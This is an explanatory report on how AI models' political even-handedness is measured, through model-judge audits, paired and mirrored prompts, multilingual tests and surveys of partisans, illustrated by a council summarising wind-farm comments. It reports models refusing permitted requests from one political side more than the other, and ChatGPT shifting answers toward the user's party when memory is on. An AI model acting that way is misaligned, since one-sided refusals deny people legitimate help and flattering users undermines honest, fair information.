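Both benchmarks use models to score other models, but only DeliberationBank has human ratings to check those scores against. The researchers gave general-purpose models a person's opinion and a summary, and asked them to rate the summary using the same guidelines that person had followed. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on how well a summary represented the person, but only 0.23 on neutrality.

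Part of this mismatch comes from differences between raters. Only one person gave each rating, and two people with the same opinion can rate a summary differently, so even a perfect judge of summaries would fail to predict some of the ratings.

DeliberationJudge did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.49 on the four qualities. It ranked the summarising models more accurately than it predicted one person's rating, although people had rated summaries from only five models. But on two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A council would need to collect ratings from residents and test DeliberationJudge against them before relying on it to judge a wind-farm summary.

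Newer studies of other texts also find moderate agreement. In *GitSearch* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated 300 context notes for helpfulness. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two open models rated summaries that experts had also rated.

| What the judge rated | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of public opinions | General-purpose models, without examples | Below 0.4 |
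| Summaries of public opinions, familiar topics | DeliberationJudge | 0.38 to 0.49 |
| Summaries of public opinions, new topics | DeliberationJudge | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Helpfulness of context notes | GPT-5.2 | 0.45 |
| Coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Fluency of the same summaries | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 | −0.42 and −0.11 |

The last two rows use a stricter measure of agreement than correlation, so their figures are only roughly comparable with those in the other rows. The negative figures mean the judges agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance.

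A model that chooses between two texts may also change its verdict when their order is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. Depending on the model, 24% to 53% of the verdicts changed with the order. A council that asks a model which of two drafts is fairer should ask again with the drafts swapped, and ignore the answer if it changes.

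None of these figures measures the error rate of the judges in Polistemics. Those judges assess one answer at a time, so they avoid the problem with pairs. Whether an answer adds a claim is also a narrower question than whether a summary represents someone well, and the best model that Zhou and colleagues tested did fairly well on a similarly narrow question. But whether an answer softens a party's language is a matter of degree, and for that question the lack of human ratings is a serious gap.

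### Neutral tone and unequal coverage

Polistemics suggests that models have nearly solved neutrality of tone, apart from softening, while DeliberationBank finds that all of them cover minority opinions less well. Both can be right because the tasks differ. A model explaining one party's position does not have to fit in other views, whereas one summarising 1,000 opinions must leave out most of the detail. Its choice of what to keep can favour common views even if every sentence is calm and fair, and none of the five impartiality questions covers omissions.

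DeliberationBank's neutrality ratings have a similar limitation. The 18 models scored within about 0.02 of one another on neutrality, much closer than on the other three qualities. But the people whose ratings trained the judge could compare a summary only with their own opinion, so they could notice a loaded word but couldn't tell if someone else's objection had been left out.

Other research also finds that models' writing can be polished but weaker in content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), model judges preferred human-written summaries to those of five models in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and human evaluators agreed with the overall result. The models' summaries were less informative and less faithful, but several matched or slightly beat the human ones on coherence or conciseness. *DOCKET* (2026) examined comments that models wrote on proposed US regulations and found that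 about 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. Claims based on personal experience almost disappeared from the models' comments.

Unequal coverage can also favour one political side. Cunningham and colleagues found that model-written summaries represented left-of-centre parties in the European Parliament more accurately, mainly because the summaries left out more of what other parties had said. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't fix this. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order, but differences between parties remained.

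## Automated audits of political even-handedness

Polistemics and DeliberationBank compare a model's text with the passages or opinions it received. To audit even-handedness, an auditor sends a model matching requests from opposed sides and compares the two replies, so no source text is needed. The comparison can show that the model refuses one side's request but answers the other's, which is hard to detect from a single reply. AI companies now run such audits on their own models and report high scores.

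### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025 Anthropic published an automated version of an audit it had done by hand. The company was under political pressure at the time. Fortune (2025) notes that President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want a good score, but it released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

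The audit uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, the two prompts concern Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. There are nine types of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story and evaluating evidence. The model answers each prompt once, and a grader (Claude Sonnet 4.5) assesses the replies on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
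- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

The grader gives each verdict as a probability. Anthropic counts anything above 0.5 as a yes and publishes the percentage of yeses. A score of 95% means that the grader rated 95% of the pairs as more likely even-handed than not. The score doesn't measure how equally the two sides were treated, and a pair that barely passes counts as much as one that passes easily.

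| Date | Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

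In the November comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so some of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude may come from this difference in set-up.

The April scores are from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The 99% comes from Anthropic's October post on the US midterms, as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. The site searched five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, which suggests that much of the rise came with earlier models.

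A model can write a one-sided essay for each side and still get a perfect score for even-handedness. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but only in 46% of its replies. That is acceptable for a chatbot that helps one person at a time, but a group statement has to serve both sides in the same text. A council should therefore care more about how often a model acknowledges opposing views than about its even-handedness score.

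### What a high score depends on

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade the replies to 250 of the prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These figures look less impressive beside the agreement that chance would produce. The six models' scores in November average 89.5%. If two graders each passed 89.5% of the pairs at random, they would agree on

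0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 81%

of them. Agreement of 92% is therefore a little over halfway from chance to perfection. Two models can also agree with each other and be wrong, and model judges often match people's ratings only moderately.

The graders' results differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only noted that the issue was complex, or one side received a clearly more persuasive argument, while Claude marked such pairs as failing. Claude's stricter grading suits a mediator better, because a resident whose case gets a vague paragraph is poorly represented even if the paragraph is polite.

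Changing the grader can alter the score more than changing the model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had models from three developers grade the same replies with a rubric based on Anthropic's. The graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs as even-handed. That 11-point range is almost three times the rise from 95% to 99%.

The definition of even-handedness matters even more. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's audit, but when Phan and colleagues tested it with Anthropic's public system prompt, its wording scored only 50.8% for symmetry. Anthropic chose its standard as a compromise, reasoning that word choice varies naturally even between balanced replies. The difference between "note" and "claim" in the two wind-farm drafts might well pass under that standard.

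The score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. At 95%, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven. If half of them favour each side, the model is inconsistent but has no overall slant, whereas if 60 favour the same side, it has a clear slant. Chance alone would rarely put more than 42 on one side, so readers would have a simple test for slant if auditors published the split.

Anthropic acknowledges that the audit mainly covers American politics, gives every topic equal weight and tests only one reply to one short prompt. The audit's tasks also differ from much of what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. People more often asked things like where candidates stood on an issue. For such questions,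 a test like Polistemics is more informative than a comparison of persuasive essays.

### How many pairs are enough

The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own test with 36 pairs. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, passed all 36 of Sonnet 5.5's pairs and 34 of Haiku 5.5's. Another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 35 for each model.

A perfect score on 36 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model treats a share p of all possible pairs unevenly, its chance of getting through n independent pairs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give it a 5% chance of a perfect score is

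p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 36 pairs this is about 8%, so a model that treats one pair in twelve unevenly could still get a perfect score by chance.

| Pairs tested without a failure | Failure rate still possible (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,350 | 0.2% |

When a large audit finds some failures, the usual margin of error for a score s is

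margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

With a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs, this gives about 1.2 points either way. But the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and Anthropic's audit has an average of nine pairs per topic. A model that gives uneven help with an essay on abortion will probably do the same with a story on abortion. To allow for this, we can multiply the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

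where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ measures how closely results on the same topic resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the margin grows to 1.9 points. If ρ is 1, the audit has in effect only 150 independent results and the margin is 3.5 points. Anthropic was therefore right not to make much of Gemini's two-point lead over Opus 4.1.

These margins of error don't account for mistakes by the grader. An audit with a million pairs would have almost no sampling error, but grader mistakes could still make its result wrong by ten points.

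The Stochastic Parrot repeated a single pair of requests, asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ten times each for a Republican and a Democratic version of an email to a neighbour. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If it were equally likely to decline either, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the model is more likely to decline the Republican version of that email, but it shows little about how the model handles other topics.

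### OpenAI's charged questions

A model that warmly agrees with whoever is asking could pass a paired-prompt audit, because it treats both sides equally well. The method in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) can detect this. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: strongly liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", while the strongly conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

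A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI found little or no bias in its models' answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in their answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. The worst scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging one alone.

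The finding about charged language matters for public consultations, where some comments are angry. If one side writes more angrily than the other, a model that copies the tone of its input may favour that side, while a model that softens strong language may favour the other. An audit that uses only polite comments would miss both problems.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT, fewer than 0.17% of its political replies would show signs of bias. That rate is still small, but it relies on OpenAI's own model to identify bias.

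Outsiders can't repeat this audit as easily as Anthropic's, because OpenAI's post gives only sample questions and a simplified version of the grading instructions. The audit also leaves out web search, which a model writing context notes would probably need. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, still refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

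### The same question in another language

Both companies focused on American politics, and OpenAI started with US English. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics to see whether what a model writes as neutral text changes with the language of the request.

For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to tell the passages in favour from those against. They then used the classifier to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides. The two ends of the scale come from each model's own passages in each language, so nobody has to decide in advance where the political centre lies.

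Of the variation attributable to language, topic or model, 62% involved language and 12% involved the model. No language produced the same lean on every topic, so a developer can't correct for language with one fixed adjustment. The 11 models also shifted in similar ways, so switching to another company's model probably won't remove the problem.

These percentages exclude the variation among passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language, which made up about 88% of the total. Those passages differed mainly because the requests were worded differently. Amayuelas and colleagues also used only one translation of each phrase, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the translator's choices. Still, a council that publishes its wind-farm summary in two languages should audit both versions.

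In a second test, Gemini 3 Flash rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs of passages for and against various positions as uneven. The worst topics for every model were gender, immigration and climate change, but not renewable energy, and only 60% to 75% of pairs on those three topics were even-handed.

Uneven pairs favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. On climate change, for example, "pro" meant supporting environmental policies. The models hedged more when arguing against a position and refused such requests more often. This pattern would concern opponents of a wind farm. However, the researchers didn't check the grader's verdicts against human ratings.

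### Swapping the countries in a conflict

Two political requests are never perfect mirror images, so some differences between the responses are legitimate. An essay for gun control, for example, needs different evidence from one against it. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by changing only the names of countries. They wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country violates international law by attacking or harming another, then swapped the two countries and kept place names, dates and all other facts the same.

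Seven open-weight models had to classify the violation, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. Claude Opus 4.5 compared 5,600 pairs of replies. It gave each pair 0 to 3 points for differences in each of five areas: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. The maximum score was 15.

To measure how much two replies would differ for reasons unrelated to politics, Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. All seven models were more uneven when the countries were rivals or at war. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

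This comparison changes the interpretation of some scores. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent bias was general inconsistency, since it scored 4.53 points on rival countries but also 3.75 on the comparison pairs. In another check, the researchers reworded only the opening sentence, without swapping the countries, and the replies still differed considerably. Swapping rival countries added 1.24 points to that difference.

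Refusals could raise or lower the scores. In 22.3% of the pairs involving rival countries, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as implausible or false for only one of the two countries. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on rival countries, 2.87, partly because it often refused to help with either version.

The grading was more thorough than in most audits. Claude judged each pair in both orders, and hiding the countries' names barely changed its scores. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave the models scores between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher on rival countries but ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. Abboud and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios instead of individual pairs, because pairs from the same scenario tend to get similar scores, which simple formulas ignore.

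### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Many earlier studies gave models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The test is inexpensive to run, and its results are easy to plot. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that a model's answers can change with how the tester forces it to choose an option, and change again when it can answer freely.

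Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by giving the test to eight models in 300 variations. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but a single run could give a misleading position.

Averaging many runs puts a model that answers at random in the centre, so a tester could mistake a weak model that doesn't understand the statements for a moderate one. The centre of a questionnaire written in 2001 also might not match any country's political centre today.

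Even a reliable questionnaire would only measure which statements a model endorses, whereas a council needs to know whether the model summarises other people's statements fairly. A model could endorse every argument for wind power and still report the opponents' case well, as a human mediator with private opinions can.

### How to audit a mediator

For a mediator, each matched pair can be a complete consultation and its mirrored copy. A council would use the same material to re-test the system after a change.

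| | Audit of a chatbot | Audit of a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two short requests | Two full sets of comments |
| What the auditor tests | A model, sometimes with its system prompt | The complete system that residents will rely on |
| What counts as failure | One side gets less help | One side loses coverage, strong language or prominence |
| Comparison | Often none | A reworded copy with the sides unchanged |
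| Unit for the statistics | A prompt pair or a topic | A consultation |
| Result | Percentage of even-handed pairs | Size and direction of the gap, by topic and language |

The reworded copy serves the same purpose as the comparison pairs in Poli-Bias. Suppose rewording the comments changes the share of opponents' points in the summary by 4 percentage points on average, while swapping the sides changes it by 10. Then only about 6 of those 10 percentage points can be due to which side the mediator was summarising.

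The auditor should measure omissions, softening, loaded verbs, order and unequal confidence separately, because an overall score can hide a serious fault in one if the others are good. The auditor should also count refusals and ignored comments separately for each side. The test set should include both angry and polite comments and cover every language in which the council will publish.

At least two models from different developers should grade each pair of drafts in both orders, with the sides' names hidden. People from both sides should then check a sample. If the graders' scores differ from each other by more than the two sides' scores do, the auditor can't claim to have found a slant or ruled one out.

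Sample size is a harder problem for a council than for an AI company. A town may have only 20 old consultations, and a perfect result on all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%. Running the mediator ten times on each consultation shows how much its drafts vary, but the sample is still only 20 consultations. A supplier that serves many councils could pool their results or add realistic invented consultations.

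Some pairs shouldn't produce matching drafts. Turbine noise doesn't cause cancer, for example, so a draft saying it does shouldn't be as confident as one saying it doesn't. The auditor should use disagreements about values or uncertain evidence for the mirrored test, and check factual claims separately.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for certain harmful biases, keep records and test for accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lawyers could argue over whether a tool that explains party positions is intended to influence votes. A tool that summarises comments on a wind farm probably falls outside this category.

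The Digital Services Act already applies to the largest online platforms, including X. They must assess at least once a year whether their services endanger civic discourse or elections, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Act. These checks could cover AI-written context notes, but neither law prescribes a test of political even-handedness. A council that wants one will have to require it in its contract with the supplier, along with the right to see the failed pairs.

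## Surveys that ask people on both sides to judge

AI companies' audits use a language model to judge whether answers are even-handed. Researchers can also ask people who disagree with each other to judge a model's answers. Three large American surveys have done this. One asked whether people approve of an answer, another which party it favours, and the third whether it represents their own view. The same answer can do well on one question and badly on another.

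### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should agree that a neutral answer fairly includes their view, and that the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. He rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide any fact that might.

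Stray and colleagues later turned the idea into a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step is to pick the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

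neutral answer = the answer y on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a council shows residents three drafts about the wind farm and a refusal to write one.

| Draft | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the wind farm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| B: gives each side's main argument | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C: notes vaguely that opinions differ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
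| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The rule chooses B. Draft C and the refusal have no gap, but both sides prefer B to either of them. Without the first step, a refusal that annoyed everyone equally would count as perfectly neutral.

The result depends on which drafts the council tries. If nobody had written B, C would be on the frontier and would win. Favoring equality can also mean giving up a large gain for one side. If a new draft scored 0.90 with supporters and 0.65 with opponents, the rule would still choose B, although the new draft would raise supporters' approval by 0.22 and lower opponents' by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues tried two other formulas, one based on the ratio of the scores and one on the lower score, and both would also choose B. They expect small changes in wording can usually produce something in between, but a council with only a few drafts could face this choice.

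### How PARETO worked

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 policy issues that divide the public mainly over values, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. A participant's side on an issue depended on their answer to one survey question about it, not on their party. This was sensible because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they saw.

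The researchers took nearly all of their prompts from Reddit and edited them lightly. Each issue had ten prompts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Some were plain questions about the death penalty or abortion, while others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Five models answered each of 200 prompts in about 150 words, with no instructions about neutrality. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, then condensed the two arguments into a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, one paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing that took no side. The order of the sides varied between prompts. This produced eight answers per prompt, or 1,600 in total.

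Each participant read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" and six other statements about fairness, bias and trust. The researchers scored "strongly disagree" as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1.

### What both sides approved

The last column of this table shows how often each kind of answer won under the formula.

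| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

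On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best scores reached 0.70 on both sides for hate speech and school vouchers, but were lower for abortion and healthcare. A score of 0.60 is an average rating a little above "neither agree nor disagree", not a 60% approval rate, so both sides mildly approved. Each score combines the answers to ten prompts, so these results apply to kinds of answer. Only about 19 people rated each individual answer, too few to say much about any one of them.

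Each side's approval of the balanced answers was about 0.06 points lower than its approval of answers that argued for that side, a drop of less than 10%. When the researchers asked about fairness instead, the drop was at most 2%. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

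Stray and colleagues take the small average loss as a sign that partisans might accept a balanced model. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in the study had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them.

Default answers leaned liberal for every model except Grok, and the gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12. Asking GPT for a balanced answer raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03, which supports using a fixed two-sided format. The researchers didn't ask the other models for balanced answers, so the format might work less well with them.

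Grok's average gap was only 0.01, but its answers were on the frontier for just 5% of issues. Like draft C, Grok got about equally lukewarm ratings from both sides. The average also obscures large gaps in opposite directions on individual issues, since liberals preferred Grok's answers on abortion and conservatives preferred them on deportation.

Charged prompts lowered approval, especially of the default answers, which fits OpenAI's finding that such prompts bring out more bias.

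A council could run a small version of this survey, but it would detect only large gaps. Suppose 60 supporters and 40 opponents rate a draft, and the ratings on each side have a standard deviation of 0.3. The margin of error for the gap between the sides is

1.96 × √(0.3²/60 + 0.3²/40) ≈ 0.12

A lean as strong as GPT's in PARETO would be barely detectable in a town that size.

### Which party an answer seems to favour

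In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their partisan slant, which produced 180,126 judgments. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

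*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, while Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them. The Democrats' judgments are therefore stronger evidence, because this tendency could explain why Republicans saw a left-leaning slant but not why Democrats did.

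The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The new answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. People saw less slant in these answers and trusted them more. The Polarization Research Lab found that the effect was strongest among Republicans.

In a later run, in late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. PARETO found Grok nearly even, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. PARETO used different prompts and a later version of Grok, and a Democrat can notice that an answer leans left and still approve of it.

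Hall's essay on that run, *AI's Political Architecture*, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. This suggests that people don't just want a model to agree with them. But the same people may have been less inclined to call an answer slanted if they already liked it, so the result doesn't establish that removing slant makes an answer seem better. The experiment with the neutrality instruction is stronger evidence that it does.

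In both surveys, everyone saw answers that a model had written in advance, so the surveys miss any adjustment a model makes to its user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party when its memory was on.

### How many viewpoints an answer covers

PARETO and the slant survey both compare two camps, but a camp can contain several views. Stray and colleagues suggest a method for choosing more than two sides. With n people and k sides, it would guarantee representation to any like-minded group larger than n/k. In a town where six of 100 residents object to the cost of the wind farm, the method would need 17 sides to guarantee them a place, which would make the draft very long.

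Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead measured the share of existing viewpoints that an answer covers. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 from the slant survey and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant wrote down their own view on three questions, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, meaning "mostly represented":

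coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by their popularity. If the two covered were the call for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, the weighted score would be 0.66.

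The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. It reached only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. On the weighted version, an answer that satisfied just the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes the threshold hard to reach.

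These results look much worse than PARETO's, partly because the pass mark is higher. A rating of 4 out of 5 equals 0.75 on PARETO's scale, and PARETO's balanced answers averaged below 0.70. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked people to rate different things, but a council that sets its own pass mark should know that its choice can greatly change the results.

The list of viewpoints also depends on who took part, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed a belief.

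Since surveys are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But each test replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, whereas people put it seventh. The differences between the models were small, but a council shouldn't rely on predictions like these to choose between drafts.

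### The same drafts under three measures

To see how the three measures can give conflicting results, suppose the town's residents hold four views. Some supporters want the income and others want clean electricity, while some opponents want to protect the ridge and others object to the cost. Draft D sets out all four views at length and keeps the residents' strong language. The results in the table are invented.

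| Draft | Approval (supporters, opponents) | Perceived slant | Views covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the wind farm | 0.80, 0.45 | Strong | 2 of 4 |
| B: gives each side's main argument | 0.68, 0.66 | Slight | 2 of 4 |
| C: notes vaguely that opinions differ | 0.50, 0.50 | None | 0 of 4 |
| D: sets out all four views at length | 0.62, 0.55 | Moderate | 4 of 4 |
| Refusal | 0.30, 0.30 | None | 0 of 4 |

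B does best under maximum equal approval. C and the refusal do best on the slant measure because neither contains anything that could favour a side. D does best on coverage, which doesn't distinguish A from B because A covers two views on the same side.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's o4-mini, which people in the slant survey rated the second most slanted model. Yet on the 15 questions that the two studies shared, it covered the most viewpoints. Across seven models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage, and they suggest there may be a trade-off. But with so few models, a correlation that strong would appear more than a third of the time even if the two measures were unrelated. The o4-mini result shows that the measures can conflict, but we don't know whether they usually do.

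Approval is the most useful of the three for a group statement, because biased drafts and empty drafts both score low on it. But averages for two large camps can hide the views of a small group. Draft B never mentions the cost, and the six residents who care about it are too few to lower the opponents' average much. The council could therefore use coverage to check which views a draft leaves out, then use approval to compare the drafts that pass.

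### People who would rather not take part

Approval ratings come only from people who agreed to read an answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, studied the earlier decision whether to join a deliberation. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 Germans, representative of the adult population in age, gender, region and education. The survey showed each respondent six tasks in a public deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising, moderating and fact-checking. It randomly attributed three to AI and three to people.

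Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points, and they expected the deliberation to be worse, by 0.29 points. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

People were especially wary of AI for summarising content and combining opinions, the tasks a council would most want to give it. They rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider AI less suited to that work. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison of tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the overall penalty.

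The penalty also varied with people's views of AI. It was small or absent among those who saw large benefits and few risks, and larger among sceptics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in who takes part. If the residents who distrust AI also tend to oppose the wind farm, some opponents might never send in a comment. The summary would then favour supporters even if the model treated the comments it received fairly, and a survey of those who did take part might find high approval on both sides.

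The respondents only read descriptions of AI, whereas people who have used an AI facilitator often like it. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people deciding whether to join a consultation have not used one either. A council could reduce the risk by offering the option of having a person read and summarise the comments.

### Approval and truth

People can approve of a false claim because they like it. If opponents welcomed the invented compensation fund and supporters hoped it would calm the dispute, a draft containing it could score 0.72 with both sides. The formula would then choose that draft over the honest draft B.

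PARETO can't show how often this happens, because Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual disputes. For example, they asked whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. Participants also had no source documents to check. Among people who liked a default answer, 24% praised its accuracy in their comments, but the study didn't test whether they were right.

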